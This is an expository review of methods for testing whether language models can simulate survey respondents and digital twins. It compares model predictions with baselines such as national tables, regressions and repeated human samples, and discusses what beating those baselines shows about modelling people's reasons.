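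This can make a model seem to favour certain groups. A model that answers 50–50 to everything is 10 points away from group B in the invented survey and 30 points away from group A. A researcher might conclude that its training data over-represented people like group B, when group B is only more evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this effect explained differences in models' apparent alignment with real demographic groups, on the census questions and other surveys.

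The newest models they tested, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, date from 2024. Even then, models with more than 70 billion parameters showed a sign of improvement, as their answers moved closer to the census after instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions).

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, turned equal shares into the zero point of a benchmark. They combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, and scored 45 models with

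score = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) ÷ TV(people, equal shares)).

This is a skill score multiplied by 100. The denominator is an average over each dataset, because dividing by a single question's value would fail whenever people split evenly.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average score, 40.80, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.55 and DeepSeek-R1 with 34.52. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Scores also varied widely between datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on American opinion polls, 47.8 on a survey of African countries, 19.6 on one of Latin American countries and −38.2 on one set of moral dilemmas.

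A model can score 40 even when its predictions are closer to people's answers than to equal shares. For example, if the real split is 60–40 and a model predicts 66–34, it scores 40, but its prediction is 6 points from the real split and 16 points from equal shares. Hu and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude from the best model's score of about 40 that its predictions are closer to equal shares. Their conclusion would follow only if models always erred towards equal shares, and many err the other way.

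Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) still cites 40.80 as the best result, so the published scores are of limited use for judging current models.

Equal shares is also a very weak baseline for group predictions. Suppose 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, equally large, answer no to a yes-or-no question. The national table predicts 85 percent for both groups and is off by 5 points for each. Equal shares predicts 50 percent and is off by 35 points on average. The national table would therefore score 86 on the benchmark's formula without distinguishing between the groups.

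Hu and colleagues tested groups separately, on questions chosen because groups differed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3.1 points lower for specific groups than for the general population on the same questions. Across the top five models, the drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for gender (1.2). These drops don't show whether the models could predict how the groups differ, because a lower score could still be above or below the score from using the national table as the prediction for each group. Comparing those two scores would show it.

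### Asking for the shares directly

The top scores on SimBench came from the direct request in the list above. Hu and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to state the percentages for a described group instead of simulating respondents. To find out whether simulated respondents would have done better, a researcher has to run both methods on the same model.

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* does this. Its author, Alexander Doudkin, works at Minds AI Labs and declares a commercial interest in synthetic panels, so his result is more credible because it goes against the usual way of validating them. He used three tick-all-that-apply questions, on media use and life events in the United States and on the most important national issues in Germany. Panels of 500 simulated respondents, each described by four demographic traits, listed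 the options that applied to them in one version and gave a probability for every option in the other.

Averaged over three models and three questions, the lists missed the published shares by 12.39 points and the direct request missed by 6.27. The direct request was closer in all nine comparisons. Repeating it 20 times and averaging made little difference, since a single request missed by 6.45 points.

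The panels did much better with probabilities, but only after a correction. The German question allowed at most two answers, yet two of the models gave probabilities that added to 620 and 760 percent per person. Once Doudkin scaled these down to the permitted 200 percent, the probability panels had an average error of 5.34 and beat the direct request in four of nine comparisons. Simulated respondents therefore estimated these shares about as well as a single direct request to the same model.

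The life-events question also covers two newer models. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Model | Panel, lists | Panel, probabilities | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.00 | 2.36 | 2.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.45 | 2.15 | 2.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.84 | 3.66 | 3.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 11.81 | 4.66 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.23 | 5.31 | 4.94 |

Predicting the same well-chosen percentage for all 13 life events gives an error of 9.37 points. Three of the five panels, including the one run on GPT-5.6 Terra, did worse than that when they answered with lists.

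Much of the error came from options that nobody in a panel picked, which happened for 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option. In two of the five life-events panels, no simulated respondent had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1 percent of real people.

### Why models describe shares better than they sample them

The models seem to have the relevant knowledge despite the empty options, because the direct requests did not fail. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* attributes the problem to how models produce single answers. On 100 American opinion questions, GPT-4o's answers for 100 profiles had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real shares. The distance was 0.22 when GPT-4o was asked once for the whole distribution, without profiles. Copying the profiles from the survey's real respondents did not help the simulation,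 which then had a distance of 0.48.

Describing still did better than simulating respondents on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's descriptions were worst, at 0.34 compared with 0.49. Poor knowledge of a topic is therefore not a reason to prefer simulated respondents.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. Temperature divides the gap between the log-probabilities of two options. For some prompts, the gap between GPT-4o's top two options was more than 14, which is odds of over a million to one. A 70–30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17 (14 ÷ 0.85), but users can't set it above 2.

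Instruction tuning makes the problem worse. The same paper tested how well small models draw answers from distributions stated in the prompt. After instruction tuning, the average distance from the stated distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Across 13 pairs of models, Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree but lowered them where opinion was most evenly spread.

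A national total can hide this collapse. If a model gives every respondent in the invented survey their group's most common answer, its national figure is 50 percent, 10 points below the survey's 60, but its group figures are off by 20 and 40 points.

For researchers who need a separate answer from each simulated respondent, the paper suggests varying the option order, question wording and profile position between calls. This reduced GPT-4o's distance from 0.46 to 0.36, still well above the 0.22 from a single description of the distribution. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also reports, on nine tasks, that describing the distribution works better for most general-purpose models.

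A method can improve the overall shares without improving the simulated respondents. Doudkin used each simulated person's probabilities to randomly draw a list of options, then checked which options people picked together. He repeated this after shuffling the probabilities between people, which keeps the overall shares but removes any connection to a particular profile. The shuffled version did slightly worse on life events and slightly better on media use, so the probabilities contained little reliable information about which answers belong to the same person.

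### Groups without published results

Every national figure in Doudkin's main comparison is public, so a model might have seen it in training. His models declined to recall the published tables, and naming the survey did not improve their estimates of the share of crime victims. But pressing two models for their best recollection of the named survey reduced their average errors across all six sets of questions he collected by 0.5 and 1.6 points, so they may have memorized some of the survey's results.

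He therefore computed the life-events shares for three narrow groups from the survey's individual records. The survey organisation publishes the national table but not these figures. He chose groups that had at least 400 respondents and whose answers differed strongly from the national shares. A model that has memorised the national table would score almost perfectly on a national test, but repeating the table for these groups produces an average error of 7.00 points. To beat that, a model needs information about the groups that the table does not contain.

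The table shows each method's error in points. For the panels, it shows the error from whichever answer format did better, which gives the panels a small unfair advantage.

| Group, all from the South | National table | Haiku 4.5 panel | Haiku 4.5 direct | GPT-4o-mini panel | GPT-4o-mini direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–29, high school or less | 8.77 | 8.51 | 9.26 | 6.32 | 8.36 |
| Men 30–44, high school or less | 6.31 | 8.87 | 6.20 | 8.38 | 9.39 |
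| Women 65 and over, four-year degree | 5.93 | 3.80 | 2.90 | 10.03 | 8.72 |

On average, the panels missed by 7.65 points and the direct requests by 7.47, so neither beat the national table. Each method did beat the table in three of its six comparisons, so this is weak evidence that the models are worse than the table. It is better evidence that good scores on published national figures do not carry over to groups. Haiku's results for older women show that a model can sometimes improve on the table by a lot.

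An exploratory analysis of 30 more groups suggests that Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash predicted fairly well which groups would be above or below average on an option, with typical correlations of 0.79 and 0.86, but put the overall level too high or too low. Doudkin measured this bias for each option on ten groups with known answers and subtracted it from the predictions for the others. Haiku's error fell from 6.08 to 4.42 and Gemini's from 5.09 to 2.77, compared with 4.87 for the national table. He designed this correction after seeing the first results and did not compare it with a regression fitted to the same ten groups, which would have been a harder test.

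### The previous wave and a second sample in Korea

South Korea's large annual media survey makes it possible to include the two hardest baselines. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, a Korean model from LG, answer as about 8,000 fictional Koreans, each described by demographic traits and a written life story. They compared the answers with the 2024 survey on eight yes-or-no items, such as whether a person uses YouTube, messaging apps or generative AI, in 14 groups defined by sex and age.

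The 2023 survey included only six of the items, so the table gives separate results for those. All figures are average errors in percentage points.

| Predictor | Six items, Gemini | Six items, EXAONE | Eight items, Gemini | Eight items, EXAONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic panel | 13.3 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 15.1 |
| National average for every group | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Panel, simple age correction | 6.9 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
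| Panel, flexible correction | – | – | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Previous wave | 3.7 | 3.7 | – | – |
| Second human sample | – | – | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Both uncorrected panels did worse than giving every group the national average. Gemini greatly overestimated how much digital habits decline with age, while EXAONE was too high on some items and too low on others. Removing the life stories raised the errors to about 22 points for both models, so the stories did contain useful information.

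The corrected panels look much better, but the corrections needed real answers from 2,598 people, 30 percent of the survey. Kim and Cho used these answers to learn each model's errors and tested the corrections on the other 70 percent. The second human sample in the table uses the same 2,598 people's answers directly, and it beat both corrected panels in all 200 random splits of the data.

The panels helped more when real answers were scarce. With about 80 answers, the flexibly corrected panels missed by 9.3 and 8.5 points, compared with 10.1 for a regression on those answers alone. Smoothing the real answers without a language model was more accurate than the Gemini panel by about 430 answers, and more accurate than the EXAONE panel by about 860.

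The previous wave should be weakest as a baseline where behaviour is changing fast. Generative AI use in Korea rose from 13.7 percent in 2024 to 31.6 percent in 2025, so the 2024 figure would have been 18 points too low a year later. New panels answering the 2025 questions were clearly closer, too high by 5 points with Gemini and 12 with EXAONE. But use of short-form video rose by a similar amount, from 69.6 to 86.5 percent, and the panels were too low by 69 and 55 points.

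The question's wording was at least partly responsible, because it described short-form video as an "OTT" service, a term Koreans associate with subscription streaming such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead, the share of Gemini's respondents who said yes rose from 32 to 77 percent. The success on generative AI is also hard to interpret. Another language model wrote the life stories, which date from 2026, so they may already reflect newer habits. A researcher who had only the panel would not have known which of the two estimates to trust.

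### Models trained on answer shares

If instruction tuning damages a model's ability to reproduce disagreement, a natural remedy is to train it on the shares themselves. Each training example pairs a question and a group with the real answers, and training adjusts the model until its probabilities for the answer letters match. Kim and Cho cite work from 2025 by Cao and colleagues that does this for groups in different countries. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* describes a version that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

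loss = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the real share of an answer and qᵢ the model's probability for it. If the real split is 60–40 and the model gives 90–10, the loss is 0.31. It reaches zero only when the two match, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that some people give approaches zero. This penalises exactly the kind of collapse that left Doudkin's options empty.

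Apart from a constant that the model can't affect, this loss equals the average log-loss over the individual people behind the shares. The training therefore rewards only frequency matching. A model that perfectly reproduced the shares in its training data would be equivalent to a lookup table, so only its predictions for new cases could show that it had learned more.

Equal shares for every answer would be too easy to beat for those predictions, because the model was trained on many real answers. For a new group and a familiar question, a fair baseline is the national table or a smoothed lookup table built from the training data. For a new question, a fair baseline is the shares from the training question with the most similar wording, or the average pattern for questions with the same answer scale. A model can learn that few people choose the ends of a ten-point scale without learning anything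 about the topic.

The results for models trained on human behaviour are mixed. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.54 on SimBench. This was better than the base model, but ordinary instruction tuning of the base model raised its score to 16.56. In *BehaviorBench*, Centaur ranked second when researchers sampled its answers one at a time and last when they asked it to describe the distribution. General-purpose models showed the opposite pattern.

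Chiron, a newer model of this kind, did better on unfamiliar studies. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) trained it on 63 social science studies and tested it on 15 others. Its normalised error in predicting the distribution of answers was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the other models. Three frontier models also exaggerated the effects of the experiments more than Chiron's base model did before training on the studies. These comparisons are between language models, so they don't show how much of the improvement would remain against the average answer pattern in the 63 training studies.

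## Removing personal details from the prompt

Another kind of control keeps the language model and removes personal details from its prompt, whereas majority answers, lookup tables and regressions replace the model with something simpler. The researcher asks the model the same questions with a full profile, with demographics only and with no profile, then compares the scores.

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without personal details in the prompt shows how much those details add, but not whether the whole system is worth using. Researchers also need to compare the system with the best available baseline. Suppose a model gets 50 percent of answers right with no profile and 65 percent with a full one, while a regression fitted to human answers gets 70 percent. The profile helps, but anyone who has the human answers should use the regression. On another question, a model might get 68 percent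 right with or without a profile, while the best available baseline gets 60 percent. The model is useful there, but none of its accuracy depends on information about individuals.

A model without a profile can still predict answers fairly well. The prompt gives it the wording of the question and the answer options, and its training text contains many opinions, so it can often produce a typical answer.

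### Interviews with a thousand people

Two studies account for much of the optimism about digital twins. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life story and their views on current issues, using a script written by sociologists. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate a person, the researchers put that person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate them.

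The participants and their simulations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, and the participants answered them again two weeks later. The simulations matched 68.85 percent of the participants' answers, while the participants repeated 81.25 percent of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the normalised accuracy of 85 percent that made the study well known.

Park and colleagues also tried weaker prompts:

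| Information in the prompt | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full interview | 0.85 |
| Bullet-point summary of the interview | 0.83 |
| A random fifth of the interview | 0.79 |
| Answers to other surveys and games (100 people) | 0.76 |
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | 0.71 |
| Short self-description | 0.70 |

Predictions from the interviews therefore scored about 14 points higher than predictions from demographics, and most of that gain remained after four-fifths of the transcript was removed. But the only predictor without a language model was a uniform random guess, which scored 27 percent before normalisation. The study did not test a majority answer, lookup table, regression or collaborative filtering, so nobody could tell how much of the 0.71 score for demographics required a language model.

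### Twin-2K-500

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) released *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for building digital twins. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about their demographics, personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and more. The researchers held back the answers to classic experiments on judgement, such as whether people keep spending on something because they have already paid for it, and had the twins predict them from the rest. Participants repeated the experiments in a later wave, which provided the test-retest ceiling.

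The twins had a distance-based accuracy of about 72 percent, or 88 percent of the ceiling. Toubia and colleagues compared individual predictions only with the ceiling and random answers, not with the average answer or any model fitted to human answers. Ahn and colleagues later found that the average answer was more accurate than the twins.

Newer language models give similar results. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the task with six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, and got accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 percent. For individual questions, the correlations between predictions and answers across people were mostly below 0.30. On about half of the tasks, these correlations were no higher than random answers could produce.

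### Nineteen studies with the same twins

Both studies relied mainly on published surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, therefore mixed replications with new material. Between April and June 2025, they ran 19 preregistered studies with participants from the *Twin-2K-500* panel, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and hidden fees. GPT-4.1 played each participant's digital twin and answered the same questions, which gave 164 outcomes to compare.

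The researchers then removed information from the prompt. Accuracy in the table is distance-based, and the correlations are across people for each outcome.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Gain over the row above | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | – | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1, no profile | 0.734 | 0.105 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1, 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.012 | 0.145 |
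| GPT-4.1, full profile | 0.748 | 0.002 | 0.197 |

The full twins beat random answers by 0.119. When the prompt contains no information about the person, 0.105 of that gain (88 percent) remains. Demographics add 0.012. The rest of the profile, with hundreds of answers and about 128,000 characters in total, adds 0.002, which could easily be due to chance. Replacing the full profile with a summary a tenth as long makes no significant difference on any measure.

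The full profiles did not improve estimates of the population's average answer either. The twins' averages differed from the human averages by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking ten people.

In their analysis, the twins were more accurate for political moderates than for people at either end of the political spectrum. This also fits a model that mostly gives typical answers, since giving everyone a middling answer would produce the same pattern on political questions. But the twins were also more accurate for people with more education and income, which a tendency towards typical answers would not obviously explain.

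### Why the correlations look better

Accuracy barely changed, but the correlation rose from 0.080 without a profile to 0.197 with a full one. An invented example with five people answering on a scale from 0 to 100 shows how this can happen.

| Person | Real answer | Prediction, no profile | Prediction, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| 2 | 65 | 60 | 59 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
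| 4 | 75 | 60 | 61 |
| 5 | 80 | 60 | 62 |

The predictions miss by 10 points on average in both columns, so accuracy is 90 percent in both. But adding the profile puts the five people in the right order, which raises the correlation from zero to one. Accuracy stays the same because the predictions with the profile are too low for nearly everyone and far too close together.

The results were similar for a measure of how little control participants felt they had. Adding the full profile to demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy increased only from 0.892 to 0.907.

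Personal details therefore help GPT-4.1 tell people apart, which a researcher who looked only at accuracy would miss. The help is modest, but that matters less for ranking a thousand customers by likely interest than for predicting what one customer would say.

The prompt without a profile already reaches a correlation of 0.080, so part of the 0.197 does not depend on information about individuals. This is probably because participants in an experiment see different versions of a question. If one version leads both people and the model to give higher answers, their answers will correlate across participants even though the model has no information about any of them. Demographics add 0.065 to the correlation and the rest of the profile adds 0.052, so the other details matter almost as much as demographics on this measure.

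### The same profiles in a fitted model

Peng and colleagues gave the same profiles to XGBoost to find out whether the profiles or the language model limited the results. XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. They trained a separate model for each of 106 outcomes, using 50 to 650 participants' answers to that outcome, and scored it on other participants.

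This is a measure of human-answer equivalence, and the result depends heavily on the score:

- On correlation, the full twins matched XGBoost models trained on about 180 answers. When both methods had only demographics, the figure was about 225.
- On accuracy, the twins matched XGBoost models trained on only about 75 answers.

A company with 100 answers to a question would therefore get more accurate predictions from XGBoost but a better ranking of people from the twins. The twins' main practical advantage is that, unlike XGBoost, they also work when the company has no answers.

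Both figures probably make the twins look better than they are. XGBoost had to choose among hundreds of profile variables with as few as 50 examples, and a simpler method might have needed fewer answers. The accuracy comparison did not include the plain average of the training answers. Ahn and colleagues found that the average answer of all the other participants beat these twins, and the average of a much smaller sample might be nearly as good.

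Even with 650 answers, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29 with full profiles and did not exceed 0.18 with demographics. Peng and colleagues conclude that the profiles, despite their length, contain limited information about these outcomes. If so, a better language model could improve on 0.197, but probably not by much unless the profiles included different questions.

### Interviews with a newer model

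*Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors*, the mega-study's 2026 version, describes five ways twins distort people's answers. In one of its tests, twins resembled the model's generic answers more than they resembled their human counterparts. Park and colleagues repeated this test in a retitled revision of their study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which uses Claude Opus 5.5.

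When the prompt included only a participant's demographics, Opus gave the same answer as it did without a profile 75 percent of the time and the same answer as the participant 61 percent of the time. When the prompt included an interview and survey answers, Opus matched these participants more often than it matched its no-profile answers, 73 percent of the time compared with 64 percent.

The revision also adds the baselines missing from the original. The table shows the share of General Social Survey answers that each predictor got right.

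| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5, short self-description | 59.7% |
| Opus 5.5, demographics | 60.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B, demographics | 62.2% |
| Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4% |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.6% |
| Opus 5.5, interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5 27B, interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% |

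Opus with demographics does only about one point better than always giving the most common answer. Normalising that baseline's score by the retest rate gives 75 percent (own calculation), so the original study's 71 percent for demographic agents probably did not require simulating anyone. The study's 85 percent for interview agents is more impressive than its critics might expect, though, because it is about ten points above the normalised baseline.

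Given interviews and survey answers, Opus closed 67 percent of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the retest rate (own calculation). It tied with the boosted trees, although the trees learned from other participants' answers to the target questions. This is among the strongest results for a language model that has not been trained on the survey. The much smaller Qwen model did better still after fine-tuning on participants' answers.

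Some of this success comes from reading answers already in the transcript. Participants give the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions during the interview. If Opus gets all of those right, and they would be as easy to guess as the rest without the transcript, they would explain up to four of the ten points that interviews add (own calculation). For another four in ten questions, the transcript contains evidence from which the model can infer an answer. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

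The profiles were much less useful for predicting choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus's predictions were off by 0.27 with demographics and by 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.28 for predicting each game's average choice. Adding the interviews and survey answers also lowered the correlation with people's choices from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.50. People's accounts of themselves may be a poor guide to what they do with money at stake, and the model still tended just as strongly to choose what a rational player would.

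The relevance of a profile seems to matter more than its length. Zhang and Ma had four models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 Plus, predict answers to a personality questionnaire. Prompts with only the details most relevant to personality did nearly as well as full profiles, and sometimes better. Prompts with demographics alone, or with no personal details, produced lower correlations.

This may explain much of the disagreement between the two research groups. The interviews cover some of the same topics as the General Social Survey, while the mega-study tested whether a general profile could predict reactions to things like a new hiring algorithm. The choice of model may also matter, since the mega-study's main results come from GPT-4.1. However, the mega-study also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, and GPT-4.1 performed best overall.

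### Giving the model somebody else's profile

Removing a profile deprives the model of information about the person and also stops it from answering as anyone in particular. A researcher can separate these effects by giving the model another person's real profile.

Wang, Shan and Ku used this control in *Necessary for What?* in November 2026. Every prompt contained eight of a respondent's answers to other questions. Alongside those answers, they put the respondent's own demographic profile, a randomly chosen respondent's profile, a profile from census data or an invented persona, or no profile. They tested eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on a Pew survey about economic inequality and on national identity questions from the American part of an international survey. They gave the same information to a logistic regression fitted to other people's answers.

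Once a model had the eight answers, adding the person's own profile improved individual predictions only slightly. The median model's Brier score fell by 3 percent on the Pew survey and 1 percent on the other survey.

Giving the models another person's profile improved population estimates about as much as giving them the respondent's own. Shuffling the profiles leaves the overall mix of ages, incomes and religions unchanged, so if the prompts contained nothing but profiles, the estimated population shares would be identical. An improved population estimate is therefore not evidence that a model has captured anything about particular respondents. The estimates were also poor. When the models had only the eight answers, their estimates were 22 to 51 points from the real shares, compared with about 2 points for the regression.

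### Following the label

Comparisons between groups depend much more on whose profile is in the prompt. Wang and colleagues took all the pairs of groups that clearly differed among real respondents and checked how many of those differences the models reproduced. On the Pew survey, the median model reproduced 22.6 percent when given earlier answers alone and 41.8 percent when given the respondent's own profile.

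To find out where these differences came from, the researchers paired each person's answers with somebody else's profile and then sorted the predictions in two ways:

| Groups defined by | Pew survey | National identity survey |
|---|---|---|
| The profile in the prompt | 36% | 25% |
| The respondent's actual traits | 12% | 12% |

Wang and colleagues call this label-following because the difference a model predicts between two groups depends mainly on the profiles it was shown, and much less on the people whose answers are paired with those profiles. For example, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. In the median model, predictions for these two groups differ by 51 points when sorted by the income label the model was shown, but by only 2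 points when sorted by people's actual incomes.

A lookup table whose only input is a demographic label can still match every group difference in a survey. Checking that simulated respondents reproduce the right differences between rich and poor, or old and young, therefore cannot show that they represent anyone as an individual.

Following the labels can be reasonable, because a model cannot detect that a profile belongs to someone else, and a person's stated income is good evidence about whether they own stocks. The regression also followed the reassigned labels, but it made more use of the eight answers. When the researchers grouped people by their actual traits, the regression reproduced 27 percent of the Pew differences and 15 percent of the others. The median language model reproduced 12 percent of the Pew differences, so the eight answers contained information about those differences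 that the model did not use.

The label works much better for people's circumstances than for their attitudes. With the correct profile, the median model reproduced 76 percent of the Pew differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22 percent of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92 percent and 77 percent, respectively. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate income in retirement, but in seven of the eleven models' answers, atheists were more likely to say so.

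Most of the models' group differences were too small, at about a fifth of their real size for the median model. This seems to contradict the studies by Chen, Bang and their colleagues, in which models exaggerated the influence of politics, but the measures differ. Those studies mainly compared the share of variation that a trait explains, which can be high even when groups differ little, if answers within each group hardly vary. Wang and colleagues compared the gaps between groups in percentage points, averaged the models' probabilities instead of collecting single answers, and included traits such as religion and ethnic origin, for which the models did worst.

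In each of five model families, the larger version reproduced 6 to 18 points more of the Pew differences than the smaller one. The researchers also ran GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on the Pew survey. The best models of any kind reproduced about 60 percent of the differences, compared with 82 percent for the regression. GPT-6.1 Terra also depended more on having the right profile, since somebody else's profile improved its population estimates only a third as much as the person's own.

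## What beating a baseline shows about reasons

When a model scores no better than a table of past answers, it is tempting to conclude that the model does not represent anyone's reasons. The score supports a weaker conclusion, which rests on two premises:

1. A model that represents people's reasons should predict some answers that frequencies cannot.
2. On this test, the model predicted no better than frequencies did.
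3. Therefore, the model's score on this test is no evidence that it represents reasons.

According to the first premise, better evidence would include correctly predicting that Anna and Ben will disagree about a patient who is in no pain.

The stronger conclusion, that the model represents no reasons at all, needs a further premise: a model that did represent reasons would probably have won this particular test. Whether that is true depends on the test. One way to make this precise is to compare two probabilities:

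strength of evidence = P(result | model represents reasons) ÷ P(result | model does not)

Suppose a test gives every predictor only a demographic profile, and any good model has a 90 percent chance of tying with the lookup table, whether or not it represents reasons. The likelihood ratio for a tie is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so a tie should not change anyone's mind about whether a good model represents reasons.

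Suppose that on another test, a model that represents reasons has a 70 percent chance of beating the baseline, and a model that does not has a 10 percent chance. A win is then 7 times as likely if the model represents reasons, so it should raise someone's confidence that the model does so from 50 percent to 88 percent. A failure is one-third as likely (0.3 ÷ 0.9), so it should lower that confidence from 50 percent to 25 percent.

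### A perfect reasoner and a collaborative filter

Suppose the statement in the invented survey is that a doctor may end the life of an incurably ill patient who asks for it. Imagine a predictor that has exact data on why people in group A answer as they do: 50 percent agree because they want to prevent suffering, 30 percent agree because they think people have the right to decide, and 20 percent disagree. If its only information about a person is that they belong to group A, its best prediction is an 80 percent probability that they agree.

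The lookup table gives the same 80 percent without any information about reasons, and no predictor that sees only the profile can do better. The perfect reasoner would outperform the table only if the question changed. If the new question described a patient in no pain, the reasoner would predict that agreement in group A falls to 30 percent, while the table would have no entry for that question.

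Matrix factorization can beat the table using people's past answers, without representing any reasons. A model given the same answers may be doing the same, so beating the table is not enough to show that the model represents reasons.

### Comparisons that carry information

A comparison helps explain why a model beats or loses to a baseline only if both have the same inputs. If the model gets a two-hour interview and the baseline gets only age and sex, the extra information could explain the model's entire lead. A zero-shot model usually has less information than the baseline, so a loss is hard to interpret but a win is more impressive.

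The baseline also has to be the strongest available. A model that beats a baseline that always predicts the majority answer may be matching how often each group gives each answer, and one that beats a lookup table may be relying on correlations between answers. A researcher can fit several baselines, choose the best using part of the fitting data, and compare the model with that one.

Finally, the test must use cases where frequencies and reasons lead to different predictions. American presidential votes are a poor test because party alone predicts them almost as well as party and policy views together. Before collecting answers, the researcher can write down what each approach predicts and keep only the questions or conditions where the predictions differ.

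### Two countries and a fall in price

In an invented example, 60 percent of people in each of two countries, Velia and Torrin, oppose a plan for the state to pay for fertility treatment. Opponents in Velia have religious objections to creating embryos in a laboratory, while those in Torrin think the plan costs too much. Then a new technique makes the treatment much cheaper, and three-quarters of Torrin's opponents would accept the plan at the new price. The table shows how much opposition each method predicts after the price falls.

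| Basis of the prediction | Velia | Torrin |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Everyone opposes | Everyone opposes |
| Lookup table or regression on demographics | 60% | 60% |
| Collaborative filtering | 60% | 60% |
| Average effect of earlier price cuts | 40% | 40% |
| People's reasons | 60% | 15% |

The lookup table and the regression predict no change because their inputs (age, religion and income) haven't changed. Collaborative filtering could do well at predicting who opposes the plan, since opponents are likely to be regular worshippers in Velia and critics of public spending in Torrin. But the price isn't one of its inputs either.

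A stronger baseline would use earlier surveys about other policies that became cheaper. If opposition to those policies fell by 20 points on average, the baseline would predict 40 percent in both countries. Predicting a fall in Torrin alone requires some representation of why people in each country object. Predicting 15 percent also requires an estimate of how many opponents would accept the new price.

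The original survey had identical results in both countries, so it can't be used to choose between these predictions, but a survey experiment could. Before the price falls, the researcher randomly gives half the people in each country a question that mentions the current price and the other half one that mentions the lower price. With 500 people per version, her estimate of the change in each country would typically be off by about 3 points (own calculation), which is small compared with the 45-point fall in Torrin predicted from people's reasons.

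She could make the test stricter by telling another group that religious leaders now accept the treatment. Opposition should then fall in Velia and stay about the same in Torrin. A model that had learned only that opinions in Torrin change easily would get this wrong.

A model could pass both tests without deliberating as a person does. It might have learned from its training text how people who object to costs react to lower prices. If it applied this pattern to the right people in the right country, its predictions would still depend on their considerations, which is all that reason modelling requires.

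### Whether correlations already contain the reasons

Defenders of frequency methods might reply that stable correlations among attitudes already encode people's reasons. Opposition correlates with worship in Velia and with dislike of public spending in Torrin because people in the two places object for different reasons. On this view, a collaborative filter that has learned these correlations has in effect learned the reasons.

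People's reasons affect how their answers correlate, and those correlations may be enough to predict answers to questions already in the survey. But different reasons can produce the same correlations. Suppose Torrin's opponents don't care about the price after all, and oppose the plan because the party they support, which campaigns against public spending, told them to. Opposition would still correlate with dislike of public spending, and the filter would learn the same numbers. A lower price, though, would change few minds unless the party also changed its position.

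Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. A relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Collaborative filtering could distinguish the two versions of Torrin if earlier surveys had asked about the plan at several prices, but it still could not predict the effect of a change that nobody had studied.

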